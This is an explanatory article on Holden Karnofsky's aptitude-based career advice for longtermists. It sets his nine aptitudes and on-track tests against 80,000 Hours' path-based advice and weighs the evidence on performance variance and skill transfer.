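# Holden Karnofsky's aptitude-based career advice for longtermists

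## What did Karnofsky propose, and how did it differ from existing advice?

Holden Karnofsky set out his aptitude-based career advice in June 2021, in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled "My current impressions on career choice for longtermists". He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He advised people early in their careers to pick an aptitude, a cluster of skills they could build in many jobs and causes and later apply to others, and to find out whether they could become very good at it. The established advice for his audience started with choosing a problem to work on.

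That audience belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. He was writing specifically for its longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) explain in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* that the relevant effects may unfold over thousands or even millions of years. Career advice for longtermists therefore tended to concentrate on existential risks, events that would end humanity's future or leave it permanently much worse. Chief among these were AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and extreme climate change.

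Much of that advice came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit founded by Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill that helps people who want to do good with their careers. By November 2019, it recommended that people first ask which global problems are most pressing and which of those to work on, then what is holding up progress on them and which careers might help. People would narrow down the resulting shortlist only after these steps, partly by personal fit (the chance of excelling at a given kind of work if one works hard at it) and partly by whether to build career capital first (the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that put someone in a better position to have impact later).

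### Too few jobs to learn from

Karnofsky thought this order left many people stuck. Longtermism was young, and few jobs involved working directly on its goals. The pseudonymous Forum post *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes 20 applications in twelve months, all for positions in longtermism, movement building or supporting work such as grantmaking. None led to an offer. That is one applicant's experience, but Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' director of research, also complained in *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (2020) that too many people were aiming at a handful of well-known organisations, which could not absorb thousands of them. He suspected that 80,000 Hours had contributed by talking about those organisations more than others. The 80,000 Hours job board at the time listed 131 positions in AI research and policy and 66 in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness,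 and many of the board's employers had no connection to effective altruism.

Karnofsky thought the scarcity of jobs also made it harder for people to learn what they were suited to. Whether a suitable opening exists in a given year is partly luck, so someone who fails to get one of five jobs cannot easily tell whether she is wrong for the work or was unlucky, and has little idea what to try next. Getting the job doesn't fully solve this, since a good first year of a 20-year plan is weak evidence of how year 15 will go. He said his alternative would make it easier to start finding out what sort of work suits you, but would not make the jobs easier to get.

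### Paths and aptitudes

A path, in Karnofsky's usage, is a career plan aimed at a particular role, often on a particular problem or even at a particular organisation. Aptitudes are broader, and his list of them includes running organisations, doing research, communicating ideas and writing software. He illustrated the difference on the 80,000 Hours podcast later in 2021, asking Wiblin to imagine two project managers. One hopes to learn skills that will get her a project management job at an effective altruist organisation. The other has no such plan and is just trying to improve at project management and see whether she is good at it. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations turn out not to need project managers, but an AI lab outside the movement has a job that didn't exist when the two started. The job takes many of the same skills as project management, though it is a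 different role, and whoever does it well gets a say in some important decisions.

Neither manager expected this job. Karnofsky's point to 80,000 Hours was that the second had spent her time on the better question, whether she was good at her work or should switch. The case is made up and doesn't show how often careers go this way. Both women have spent years managing projects, so the first may be just as employable as the second, a point Karnofsky didn't dwell on. But by watching for an opening at the right organisation, she risks missing the evidence, available all along, about whether she should be managing projects at all.

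He described applying the same priority in his informal coaching calls. Callers would begin with the kind of position they wanted in ten years. He would set that aside and ask which jobs they were considering now, what they had been good at and enjoyed before, and what each job would involve day to day. He often ended up giving people permission to do what they already wanted.

Wiblin found the distinction "pretty blurry". If someone takes a project management role to build the aptitude, and judges her progress by whether colleagues think she is excelling, that looks a lot like the first stage of a career path. Karnofsky granted that the line was fuzzy and that some of his aptitudes, such as academia, simply were paths. Someone who wants to be an economics professor should get an economics PhD, and the framework has nothing to add. His post says much the same of information security. This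 concession only slightly weakens his case, because an academic career has known steps and people who will tell you how you are doing, so it already supplies the feedback he wanted aptitudes to provide. The distinction matters most when the route to a job is unclear and the job may not exist yet, which was true of many of the jobs his readers wanted.

Wiblin also asked whether aptitudes were just another name for career capital. Karnofsky answered that an aptitude is a kind of career capital, but that "which aptitude should I build?" is a question people can act on. Someone who guesses "communicator" can almost certainly find a job that involves communicating, and can learn from doing it whether the guess was right. If the guess is "biosecurity", they may not find a job in it, and the daily work may reveal little about whether it was the right cause to choose.

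A harder objection, raised by Wiblin, was that skills may not transfer between problems as easily as the framework assumes, because people are often hired for their years of experience with a problem and their contacts in the field. Karnofsky thought this was true of some jobs. A policy adviser on AI must at some point learn a great deal about AI, whereas a good manager may never need to become an expert in the field. He added that several of the best AI scientists he knew had started in biology or physics and caught up very quickly. These examples include only people who switched successfully, so they don't show how many tried and failed.

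It is hard to say how much Karnofsky disagreed with 80,000 Hours, and its staff said so too when a Forum reader asked them. They agreed with the vast majority of the post, thought that Karnofsky probably put more weight on personal fit than they did, and admitted that their list of priority paths often overshadowed their own broad career categories. Todd had raised a similar worry in 2020, in the conversation that Koehler and colleagues published. He imagined a reader who manages to become a passable economist because 80,000 Hours favours economics, when she would have been outstanding at psychology. Wiblin found the amount of agreement "slightly suspicious". He had also told listeners that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder, which is a reason not to treat the two sides of the interview as independent. But Todd's worry and Wiblin's complaint about narrow job searches both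 predate the post, so the organisation was not simply adopting its funder's views.

### Where the idea came from

Karnofsky's own career followed the pattern he recommended, although he did not plan it that way. He left college wanting to earn money and live in New York, and took the most convenient and best-paid of three offers, at a hedge fund. A year later he moved to a second fund, as he told 80,000 Hours in *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013). The firm was good at predicting things that are hard to quantify, such as macroeconomic events, and he wanted to learn how, though he did not expect the job to be the one with the most impact. While there he tried to give away some of his own money, found no useful comparisons of what charities achieve, and co-founded GiveWell to produce them. GiveWell's work was largely answering poorly defined questions, which he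 credited the fund with teaching him to do. Open Philanthropy grew out of a GiveWell project called GiveWell Labs.

In the 2013 interview, Karnofsky already argued for starting with what a person is good at. He wrote the social impact of a job as E × S, where E is how effective someone is at the work and S is how much good each unit of that effectiveness does. People can usually estimate E much better than S. S is easy to judge in some cases, such as selling tobacco, but he thought it close to hopeless to work out whether software or nonprofit fundraising has the higher S. He also argued that doing well early brings status, credentials and contacts, which a person can later take to a job where S is high.

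In *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice*, a summary of a call he held in January 2014, Karnofsky (2014) separated the question of how to turn your talents into something of great value from the question of where to apply them. He thought the first deserved more attention from people early in their careers. He said this advice suited his callers, most of whom believed they could succeed at many things and wanted to pick the highest-impact one. He would have given very different advice to people in other situations.

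An interview from the same month, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*, explains the reasoning behind that order. Karnofsky argued that people can change cause fairly easily in mid-career but find it hard to change the kind of work they do. For example, a tobacco salesperson who becomes excellent at selling can move to raising funds for a charity. Ten years on, they may find that the most important cause is one nobody would have picked at the start. His interviewer worried that pursuing fit would keep people close to what they had already tried, since nobody knows they are good at something they have never done. Karnofsky largely agreed. By fit he meant a path that someone could realistically see ending in outstanding success after years of hard work, rather than a job they already do well.

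By August he was applying the same idea to Open Philanthropy's own priorities. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014), he explained that its list of causes was meant for donors, and that a low ranking was no reason to avoid working in a field. Energy and climate change ranked low because they already had plenty of funding, but they could always use another good person. A talented newcomer with a fresh idea can advance a crowded field in a way that another grant may not. Fit with the work could well matter more than the difference between two good causes.

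The central idea was at least seven years old when Karnofsky's Forum post appeared. The post addressed the advice to longtermists and added a sorted list of aptitudes, with suggestions for trying each one and signs of being on track.

### The longtermist label

One reader, who supported effective altruism but was ambivalent about longtermism, objected to that last change. The reader commented that most of the aptitudes were just as useful for other ways of doing good, and that only software engineering and information security seemed specific to longtermism. The reader thought the title made it sound as though other altruists were not worth considering, and compared it to labelling something career advice for women when gender mattered to only a few parts of it.

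Karnofsky replied that his work now focused on longtermism, and that he thought it the thorniest and most frustrating area for career choice. He suspected much of the advice would generalise but did not want to claim so without being sure, and he thought a list for the whole movement would have had obvious gaps. He said he regretted that the framing had felt unwelcoming, and linked to his explanation from the post.

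The reader seems to have been right about the method, since Karnofsky had recommended much the same thing in 2014 to people considering climate policy, science or business, without mentioning the far future. His defence works better for the shortage of jobs that made the advice pressing, and for his list of aptitudes, which he chose for their potential to contribute directly to longtermist goals.

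### How he meant people to use it

Karnofsky closed the post by discouraging readers from "taking advice", by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they thought a particular person would want them to do. He had spent much less time on the subject than 80,000 Hours, and career choice is so personal that an adviser can easily miss something decisive about someone's temperament or circumstances. On the podcast he guessed that the person asking for advice has perhaps 99 per cent of the relevant information. His own views came mostly from looking at people whose work he admired and asking how they had got there. He doubted that anyone could have well-justified empirical beliefs about career choice in general.

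Karnofsky called the usual path-based advice good and wanted people to consider several frameworks, because any one of them can miss something. 80,000 Hours reported his position that way in its notes to the episode *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Even so, readers have sometimes taken him to be offering a replacement for path-based advice, and the accompanying abstract describes an approach that develops aptitudes "rather than" focusing on particular paths or causes.

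His answers to Wiblin show how he would combine the two frameworks. Someone who accepts his views about the importance of AI and has two exciting offers, one of them in AI, should take the AI job even if it is somewhat less exciting. If the only AI job on offer is dull and teaches little, a job elsewhere that teaches a lot is better. Once someone has become very good at a kind of work, wants to stay in it and has stopped growing quickly, Karnofsky said that he switches frameworks and starts to sound much more like 80,000 Hours, trying to find that person a job in AI.

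## How does someone choose an aptitude and tell whether it is working?

In Karnofsky's method, a person guesses which aptitude they might become very good at and takes a job or starts a project that exercises it. After a year or more, they compare their progress with his on-track test for that aptitude, which lists signs that someone is developing it well. They continue if the signs are good and otherwise guess again. He thought most good careers involve a lot of this, with people discovering that a job isn't what they had pictured and changing course.

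### Making the first guess

Karnofsky offered two rules of thumb for choosing. One is to minimise N, the number of people more in demand than you for the aptitude. He put this more simply as "Do what you'll succeed at." The other is to take your intuitions and feelings seriously. Becoming professionally in demand takes years of work, and people who enjoy the work are more likely to put in those years. Karnofsky also thought that people learn better when they follow their curiosity. He thought their next step should usually be to try what attracts them, even if an estimate of impact favours something else, though he didn't claim that their instincts point to the right final career.

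Minimising N literally would be odd, because the same rank can mean very different prospects in different fields. The thousandth most sought-after software engineer in a country probably has her pick of jobs, while the thousandth most sought-after actor may not make a living from acting. People starting out also can't count how many others are ahead of them, so the informal version is easier to use.

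The two rules can also conflict, most obviously for people who long to be entertainers. In the podcast interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky, who had wanted to be a novelist for much of his life, warned against jobs that everyone wants, where someone might spend five years fetching coffee in the hope of an audition. He would steer such people toward work with less competition for each job, unless nothing he said could dissuade them. He also limited his advice to the aptitudes on his list, since he thought plenty of others were far less likely to lead to useful work.

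Karnofsky suggested a starting question for some aptitudes. People considering government can ask which institution they could be happy and productive in for a long time while playing by its rules. Would-be communicators can ask what type of person they understand better than most longtermists do. *Career Aptitudes Reflection Exercise*, a Forum worksheet loosely inspired by his post, takes readers through the choice in 45 to 60 minutes, which may improve their guess, though they still have to test it by doing the job.

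### The nine aptitudes

Karnofsky listed these nine in 2021 and expected that he had missed some.

| Aptitude | What it involves | How to try it | Signs of being on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation building | Management, operations, recruiting, fundraising and other skills that most organisations need | A job at almost any organisation, ideally a small one that is growing | Raises, promotions and good reviews; glowing references from impressive colleagues |
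| Politics and bureaucracy | Rising to an influential post in a government or a body such as the World Bank | Almost any job at the chosen institution, after talking to people later in their careers there | Fast, impressive advancement by the institution's standards, at a pace you can sustain |
| Research on core longtermist topics | Working out answers to questions such as which causes are most promising | Self-study and public writing, academic study, or a job full of hard judgement calls | Four milestones (below), mostly within a year of full-time work |
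| Communication | Putting well-grounded ideas across to a particular audience | Journalism, public relations, a blog or a podcast, with regular feedback | Success by the field's usual standards, or a growing following; fairly clear in two to three years |
| Entrepreneurship | Founding an organisation that can keep working well after you leave | Starting something you badly want to exist, including an ordinary company | In the first couple of years: reasonable finances, no clear disasters, talented recruits |
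| Community building | Bringing together people with common interests and goals | Introductions, meetups and events, at first in free time | In one to three years: ten or more regulars, including a handful of highly promising people |
| Software engineering | Writing software for AI labs and for organisations that do heavy analysis | A coding course, then almost any software job, with the most talented colleagues possible | As for organisation building |
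| Information security | Protecting information from theft and tampering | Security research, or a security job, ideally at a major technology company | As for organisation building |
| Academia | A PhD, publications and usually an attempt at a professorship | The standard route in a chosen field | As for politics and bureaucracy |

Most of these tests measure whether someone is doing well in an ordinary career. Karnofsky told Wiblin that this was part of their appeal, because people who don't share your unusual views can still tell you how you are doing. After about a year in government, for example, a few peers can say whether you are moving up at a good rate or stalling. He also counted enjoyment and sustainability as evidence, since they help predict whether someone will keep improving. He thought much of a person's advancement in politics and bureaucracy depends on how long they stick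 with it.

Some readers thought Karnofsky was advising people to pursue prestige. One commenter objected that, of the longtermists he knew, more than 60 per cent of those with PhDs from top programmes regretted finishing them, and more than 80 per cent of those with medical degrees had similar regrets. Karnofsky replied that he did not want people to collect the most impressive credentials possible. He was sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone was confident of wanting a career that required one. He had suggested that people considering government try a junior role first, because they could spend years in graduate school without learning much about the job. In organisation building, the best sign he could name that someone was doing well was enthusiasm from close colleagues who were themselves impressive.

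His tests for entrepreneurship and community building are looser. He found it hard to say what being on track meant for a community builder, and thought that judging an organisation after its first couple of years was largely a matter of opinion. He also wanted most people to wait before founding anything. A founder has to handle many duties with little training or guidance, so he thought the best founder was someone who could hardly imagine working on anything else. A commenter pointed out that charities founded through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator, had done better than this advice would suggest, and wondered whether the advice applied to a well-run programme that supplied ideas, vetting and training. It may well not, since such a programme provides much of the guidance Karnofsky expected founders to do without.

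Some people combine two aptitudes into what Karnofsky called a hybrid aptitude. A reasonably strong engineer who is also a reasonably strong manager may contribute more by managing engineers than by doing either job alone. Research often goes with communication, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky suggested starting with one aptitude rather than pursuing several at once, and adding another when it would clearly improve your options.

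### What readers wanted to add

Commenters proposed at least three additions to Karnofsky's nine aptitudes. One suggested negotiation, including understanding what the other side wants and finding settlements nobody had thought of. He imagined an AI company in 2050 that makes a breakthrough and needs up to a hundred times its current resources to exploit it. People with the nine aptitudes could have founded the company, run it and kept its secrets, but none of the nine focuses on how to talk to its investors and the American and Chinese governments when their interests conflict.

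Karnofsky liked the idea and agreed with most of it, but he had tried to list aptitudes that people could test early and build careers around. He suspected that negotiation more often develops later, as someone rises in an organisation or a government. The commenter had suggested ways to begin early, such as helping to resolve conflicts among the people around you. But few first jobs are mainly negotiating, so a beginner would struggle to get the regular feedback the method relies on.

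Another commenter proposed education and training as an aptitude, with four levels of progress. The first is getting good feedback for explaining something to friends, and the last is getting good feedback for running a course or lecture series for more than 50 people. The commenter listed measuring whether students learn among the skills a teacher needs, but someone could reach the top level without measuring it. Karnofsky doesn't appear to have replied to this proposal.

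The reader who had objected to the longtermist label also said that for-profit entrepreneurship was missing from the post, noting that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism exist because some people became very rich and gave their money away. Karnofsky answered that he had mentioned ordinary start-ups as a way to learn, but agreed that they could also make money for good causes and have impact in other ways. He said he should have been clearer and added a note to the post.

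### Testing yourself at research

Karnofsky wrote most about research on core longtermist topics because he knew it well. He also considered it one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at, since it demands so much self-direction. So he thought trying it alone was a fair test, because someone who needs a manager to keep them going would probably struggle in a research job too.

The procedure is to take a question or a piece of writing, study it until you have your own view, publish that view with your reasoning, and discuss it with whoever responds. One of Karnofsky's sample questions was the chance of a nuclear winter this century. He warned that such questions quickly lead to others. This one requires estimates of how likely a nuclear war is and how much particulate matter a typical weapon puts into the air, so a beginner may do better to work on just one of those estimates. Easier exercises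 include checking one of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses or reviewing the evidence on a medical question you care about. None of this has to be original, because even writing up a widely accepted view tends to reveal points you hadn't understood.

Karnofsky described his own routine in more detail in *Learning By Writing* (2022). He reads one to three prominent pieces on each side, then immediately writes down a bold answer and defends it, long before he is qualified to have one. He lists the weaknesses in his case, reads about the one that seems most likely to change his mind, and revises his answer or switches sides. He repeats this many times before showing anyone a draft.

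His example was the claim that human life has gradually and consistently got better. He first defended it, then argued the opposite, that hunter-gatherers had some important things right and agriculture ruined them. He ended up rejecting both views. He concluded, for instance, that violence was high among hunter-gatherers, probably rose further after agriculture, and fell later, though it is hard to date when. Writing first kept his reading focused on what might change the answer, but he found the process exhausting and could never predict when he would finish.

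He gave four milestones for someone trying this:

1. They are managing to set aside the time and produce written work, which he expected to be the hardest step for many.
2. In their own judgement, they have made several new, valid and reasonably important points.
3. At least several people whose judgement they respect, and who have thought seriously about the subject, agree.
4. They are making connections that seem likely to lead to funding or jobs.

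Karnofsky guessed that someone with an excellent fit would mostly reach these in one year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week. One day a week is a fifth of full time, so the second route adds up to only 0.4 to 0.6 of a working year. Each part-time day would therefore have to achieve as much as roughly 1.7 to 2.5 full-time days.

Karnofsky reasoned that ideas develop in the background while a person is doing other things, so a year at one day a week is worth more than a fifth of a full-time year. That is plausible for this kind of work, and the last two milestones also depend on other people reading and responding, which takes months however many hours the writer puts in. Still, he called the figures a very rough guess and offered no data for them.

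The trial period starts when someone sets aside time and intends to try, even if they then get little done. A person who spends nine months failing to write has therefore used up most of a full-time year and learned something about their fit. The time frame is a guess about people with an excellent fit, so it doesn't settle when someone with a merely good fit should give up.

*The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky's account of GiveWell's first year, shows how different research feels from a job with raises and references. He reconstructed it from memory long afterwards and warned that it was probably not literally accurate. In 2007 he began writing a page to explain what GiveWell's recommendations meant. His first draft said they had found the charity that saved the most lives per dollar, which they hadn't. His next draft claimed so little that he wondered why anyone would want the year's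 work behind it. He then decided to check the websites of 48 charities that had not taken part, and got through six in the first hour. About three weeks later he was only 60 per cent of the way through, and the finished page avoided many of the points he had been trying to establish.

Nobody was in a position to tell Karnofsky he was wasting his time. A project manager who lost three weeks like this would probably hear about it from her boss. Karnofsky later judged the 2007 research "pretty bad", and none of its top charities were among those GiveWell recommended when it began to move large sums a few years later. Yet the work was a step towards that success. If GiveWell had failed, those weeks would probably have felt much the same, so a researcher can't judge progress by how the work feels and needs the outside readers in the third milestone.

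Even someone who reaches all four has no clear career ladder. A commenter observed that the blogger Scott Alexander seemed to be doing about the same thing as eight years earlier, and asked where such a career leads. Karnofsky expected many researchers to get better at tackling vague questions, and some to hire and train others. But he thought some would have their best ideas early, and he didn't think research was the aptitude most likely to offer steady progress. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023), he hesitated to recommend this sort of self-directed thinking about AI as a main career option.

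### Carrying on, switching and turning to impact

Karnofsky set no general deadline for abandoning an aptitude. Most of the time frames he gave fall between one and three years, so someone who tries three aptitudes one after another could spend three to nine years finding a good one. People can shorten the search by testing research, communication or community building in their free time. Working at a small, growing organisation also helps, because employees there often get to try several kinds of work.

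Karnofsky told Wiblin that failing at a job counts against your fit for the aptitude, though not necessarily your fit for the cause. But a capable person can fail because of a bad manager, and it may take a second job to tell whether the manager or the fit was the problem.

Karnofsky would not worry much about the impact of each year's work while someone is still improving fast. He described that impact as usually a rounding error compared with what the person could do once they were really good. In organisation building, he thought performing well matters more at first than the employer's mission, provided the work is reasonably enjoyable. To decide when to start looking for an AI job for someone, he asks them whether they are still learning and growing, and whether they want to do this kind of work long term.

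Some people don't need to wait that long. Wiblin said a few 80,000 Hours readers could already get the job they ultimately wanted, such as one in AI safety research, but went into consulting first to build career capital. Karnofsky generally agreed that they should take the job they wanted. He made an exception for someone who could work on AI but loved statistics and had many ideas about it, because statistics might make that person a better AI researcher anyway.

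### If direct work never comes

Some people will become very good at something and still never find direct work, a job spent on the problem itself. Karnofsky listed "aptitude-agnostic" contributions they can make to longtermist goals, which are open to people in any job. They can talk about longtermist ideas with friends, without pestering them, and host or improve events. They can be role models whom non-longtermists think highly of. They can also be vocal "customers" who tell the community what puts people off, a suggestion that the reader who disliked the longtermist label cited when complaining.

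Karnofsky included raising children in his list, though he felt a bit odd mentioning it and didn't mean to tell anyone to do it. He put donating late in the list because he thought people had overemphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Longtermists had no obvious place to send unlimited money, so he considered it reasonable to invest and give later, or to enter a donor lottery. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes.

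Karnofsky put most weight on being ready to switch jobs. On the podcast he described a successful person who learns that their skills matter to longtermism after all, but only if they join a strange organisation, take a giant pay cut and perhaps move house. Most people would find that very hard to accept. He thought those who could do it would need savings, deliberately cultivated psychological readiness, and enough contact with longtermists not to feel lost among them. In his view, someone who excels at their work and is truly ready to switch often has a higher expected impact than someone barely keeping a coveted longtermist job.

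That comparison depends on how likely the call is to come and how likely the person is to answer it, and Karnofsky did not quantify either. People can check their savings and contacts, but they may not know whether they would accept the pay cut until somebody offers them the job. Karnofsky repeated the advice in the 2023 piece on jobs. The chance of a call seems to have risen since the original post. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (2024), he reported that there were now a good number of promising jobs for people who knew little about AI, whereas about two years earlier he had found it hard to point to concrete opportunities.

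## Does being good at the work matter more than choosing the right work?

Karnofsky thought how well people perform usually matters more than which of several good kinds of work they choose. In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, he wrote that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them". An outstanding communicator and an outstanding software engineer may differ in how much good they do, but he expected a bigger gap between either of them and a colleague struggling at the same work.

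To turn this into career advice, Karnofsky needed two more claims. One is that doing well in an early job predicts later performance better than a career plan predicts where someone will end up. The other is that skills transfer between causes, so ten years of managing people well at a tech company would still be useful at an AI lab.

The variance claim covers only the aptitudes on Karnofsky's list, all of which he already thought useful. He told Wiblin that if you picked two of them at random, he would probably rather have someone good at one than someone okay at the other. He thought some aptitudes do more good than others at a given level of success, but he called any ranking he might offer a wild guess. It would depend on his current views about causes and on the state of the world, which could change quickly. So part of his case is that people can't predict the differences between aptitudes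 well enough to choose by them.

### A short calculation

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* multiplies the average impact of an option by the person's fit for it. Fit is the person's expected long-term productivity in the job divided by the average for others likely to take it. The illustrative numbers below compare a more valuable field with one whose average worker produces 1 unit of impact.

| Assumptions | Impact in the more valuable field | Impact in the other field |
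|---|---|---|
| Field worth 3 times as much; person average there, 10 times average in the other | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Field worth 30 times as much; same person | 30 × 1 = 30 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Field worth 3 times as much; person 4 times average there, 10 times in the other | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Field worth 3 times as much; person average there, with a 20 per cent chance of being 10 times average in the other and otherwise average | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 |

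Suppose someone would be ten times as productive in the field where she excels as in another field. If work in the other field is three times as valuable, she should stay where she is. If it is thirty times as valuable, she should move. At ten times, the two options are equally good.

The second row is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's advice than it may seem, because he was comparing aptitudes, not causes. Even if someone thinks AI is thirty times as important as another cause, managers, engineers and communicators can all work on AI, so the gap between those aptitudes could still be small. This defence depends on people being able to transfer their skills between causes.

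The third row is a problem even if the fields are close in value. Large differences between people in the same job don't show that any one person's performance varies as much from one job to another. Someone who is brilliant at one thing is often fairly good at others, and being fairly good at the more valuable work may be enough.

In the last row, the less valuable field is the better choice only if she has more than a 22 per cent chance of turning out exceptional there. This assumes she stays even if she turns out to be average. If she can find that out within a year or two and leave, a smaller chance may justify trying, which is why Karnofsky's on-track tests matter so much to his argument.

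### How much performance varies

*How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 literature review by Daniel and Todd, found that the gap in performance between workers depends heavily on the job. In simpler jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1 per cent of workers account for 3 to 3.7 per cent of output. In many other fields output is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce a large share of it, and the top 1 per cent account for 4 to over 80 per cent. Startups are at the extreme, with Todd reporting in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) that about 1 per cent of founders in a sample from Y Combinator, a startup investor, held 80 per cent of the total equity.

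If the top 1 per cent produce 3.7 per cent of the output, they are 3.7 times as productive as the average worker. Someone ten times as productive, as in the calculation, would be very rare in such a job but much more common in research or entrepreneurship. Karnofsky's list includes both of these, but also office management and accounting, where his claim has less support.

These figures describe past results, which partly reflect luck. A lottery makes a few people rich although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Some measures also exaggerate differences in skill. Daniel and Todd noted that the top 1 per cent of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median bestselling author. A commenter replied that these top authors are probably only a little more talented, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. In *On the nature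 of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis examined German fighter pilots' victories in the Second World War, American scientists' grants and Olympic medals. They wrote that it is unclear when heavy-tailed success reflects runaway dominance and when it reflects a fair chance to accumulate skill.

Differences in performance can guide a career choice only if they are predictable in advance. Daniel and Todd found the clearest evidence of this in science, where past citations predict future citations and awards, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. In his summary, Todd adds that early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. He estimated that in fields like this, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply someone's expected output several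 times.

Outside science they relied more on theory. Todd suggested that output will be relatively heavy-tailed if it depends on several abilities multiplied together, such as intelligence, effort and social skill. But multiplication alone doesn't produce a very heavy tail. When another commenter multiplied two traits that each vary about as much as IQ scores, the top 1 per cent accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the total. Daniel and Todd's best guess was still that large, predictable differences are widespread in complex work whose output can grow without much limit. They called this debatable, and said the investigation had probably made them a little less confident of it.

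### How well people can predict their own performance

Employers find it hard to pick good performers, even though they know the job and have seen many people do it. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* reproduces the results of a 2022 reanalysis of selection methods, which drew on hundreds of studies. Structured interviews did best, but their correlation with job performance was only 0.42, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. The correlation was 0.33 for short samples of the actual work and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The studies cover only the next couple of years, and longer-term predictions are probably worse. But applicants are already likely to suit the job, which makes the correlations lower than they would be across the whole population.

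These results support Karnofsky's preference for trying the work over planning without experience of it. They also suggest that a first guess about which aptitude to try will often be wrong. 80,000 Hours considers unstructured interviews the closest equivalent to going with your gut, and warns against relying on gut feelings. Karnofsky gave them more weight, but only in deciding what to try next.

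The evidence covers only one side of the comparison in his second claim. Early success in science predicts later success, but neither Daniel and Todd nor 80,000 Hours compared this with how often long-range career plans work out. When Wiblin asked Karnofsky why he thought people could judge their progress in an aptitude more easily, he said he wasn't really sure. It seemed to him that a project manager who keeps getting promoted will probably keep improving, which is a much safer prediction than where she will be working in twenty years.

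### The careers Karnofsky had seen

Most of Karnofsky's evidence came from people he knew. When Wiblin asked for examples, Karnofsky named himself and his wife, Daniela. She had tried various jobs in the tech industry, become good at managing fast-growing teams and then moved into AI. He said that nearly everyone he knew seemed to fit the pattern, although in many cases the distinction between aptitudes and paths was unclear. His colleagues at Open Philanthropy, for example, had taken jobs they thought would have a high impact, so an advocate of choosing by path could also cite them as examples.

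Karnofsky's sample suffers from survivorship bias. He started from people who were already doing great things, so he would have missed anyone who built an aptitude, became excellent at it and never found important work to do with it. Wiblin's sample included himself and others who had taken jobs early on for the sake of impact and had done very well. He admitted that his acquaintances were a peculiar selection, and he couldn't think of anyone in the sample who hadn't expected to flourish in the job they took. For these people the two approaches gave the same advice, so their success doesn't show which is better.

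Karnofsky made a stronger argument when he imagined having gone into AI at 23. He thought he would have missed deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and spent those years on approaches that turned out not to be very useful. He considered his actual experience, building an organisation to answer messy questions, much better preparation. This is his guess about a career he didn't have, but the risk of specialising early in a young field is real.

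### Whether skills transfer

80,000 Hours describes a study that gives some support to Wiblin's doubts about moving between fields. Star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm poached them, which suggests they owed part of their success to their old team and firm. They were still doing the same kind of work, so someone who changes both employer and cause might lose more.

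In the 2022 reanalysis, years of experience in a relevant field had a correlation of only 0.07 with job performance, while tests of job knowledge had a correlation of 0.40. People who learn a field quickly may therefore do about as well as those who have spent years in it, as Karnofsky said of the physicists and biologists who had moved into AI. But these figures are about job performance, and Wiblin was asking whether people would get hired.

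A reader further on in their career defended Karnofsky from experience. This reader wrote that most of what people learn in their first jobs has nothing to do with the topic they work on. They learn to manage their boss, plan their time and ask for help effectively. Someone who is refused help may assume the other person was unwilling, and only realise years later that they had asked badly. The reader added that people eventually stop learning much in a job, and should then think about moving to something with more impact.

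### Emergencies and new fields

Linch, the commenter who had said that many longtermists he knew regretted their PhDs and medical degrees, also doubted that spending years mastering a field was the best preparation. He thought many outlier successes came from short periods of extremely intense work, as when early cryptocurrency traders saw an opportunity and rearranged their lives to take it. He said that amateurs such as the modeller Youyang Gu had often done better than established experts during the COVID-19 pandemic, though he made an exception for the mRNA vaccines. He also had the impression that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important work in AI safety.

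Karnofsky expected generally competent people to be valuable during "crunch time", when the most important decisions are being made, if they were willing to drop everything for a job outside their speciality. If so, people might prepare better by throwing themselves into smaller emergencies now than by advancing steadily in a competitive profession.

Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed after investing much less time when a situation is new and neglected, but he was less sure that the most important situations would be like this. He expected many of the best opportunities to go to people who were already senior in AI labs or governments, knew how to run large projects, had big audiences or had worked with large AI models for years. A generalist can't acquire any of these quickly. He also doubted that dropping everything takes practice. But he thought that joining a field where people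 can reach the top unusually quickly could be an excellent move.

A third commenter said the successful crypto traders they knew of had been world-class at something relevant, partly through long practice. Linch agreed that many had been great traders or programmers first, but he also knew of people who had mostly flown back and forth to Korea to get around its capital controls, which takes less training. All these examples have the same weakness as Karnofsky's, because they include only people who succeeded and leave out those who dropped everything for an opportunity that came to nothing.

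Karnofsky and Linch both wanted people to be ready to switch, but they disagreed mainly about how to spend the years beforehand. Karnofsky's answer seems safer for most people, because an aptitude is useful even if no emergency arrives. Linch's is more attractive to someone who already sees a new field opening up.

### People who are exceptional at nothing

Much of Karnofsky's case rests on the rewards of being outstanding. Wiblin worried about people who will never be outstanding at anything but could be good at something important. If they focus on whatever they do best, they may end up with neither an important job nor the benefits of excellence.

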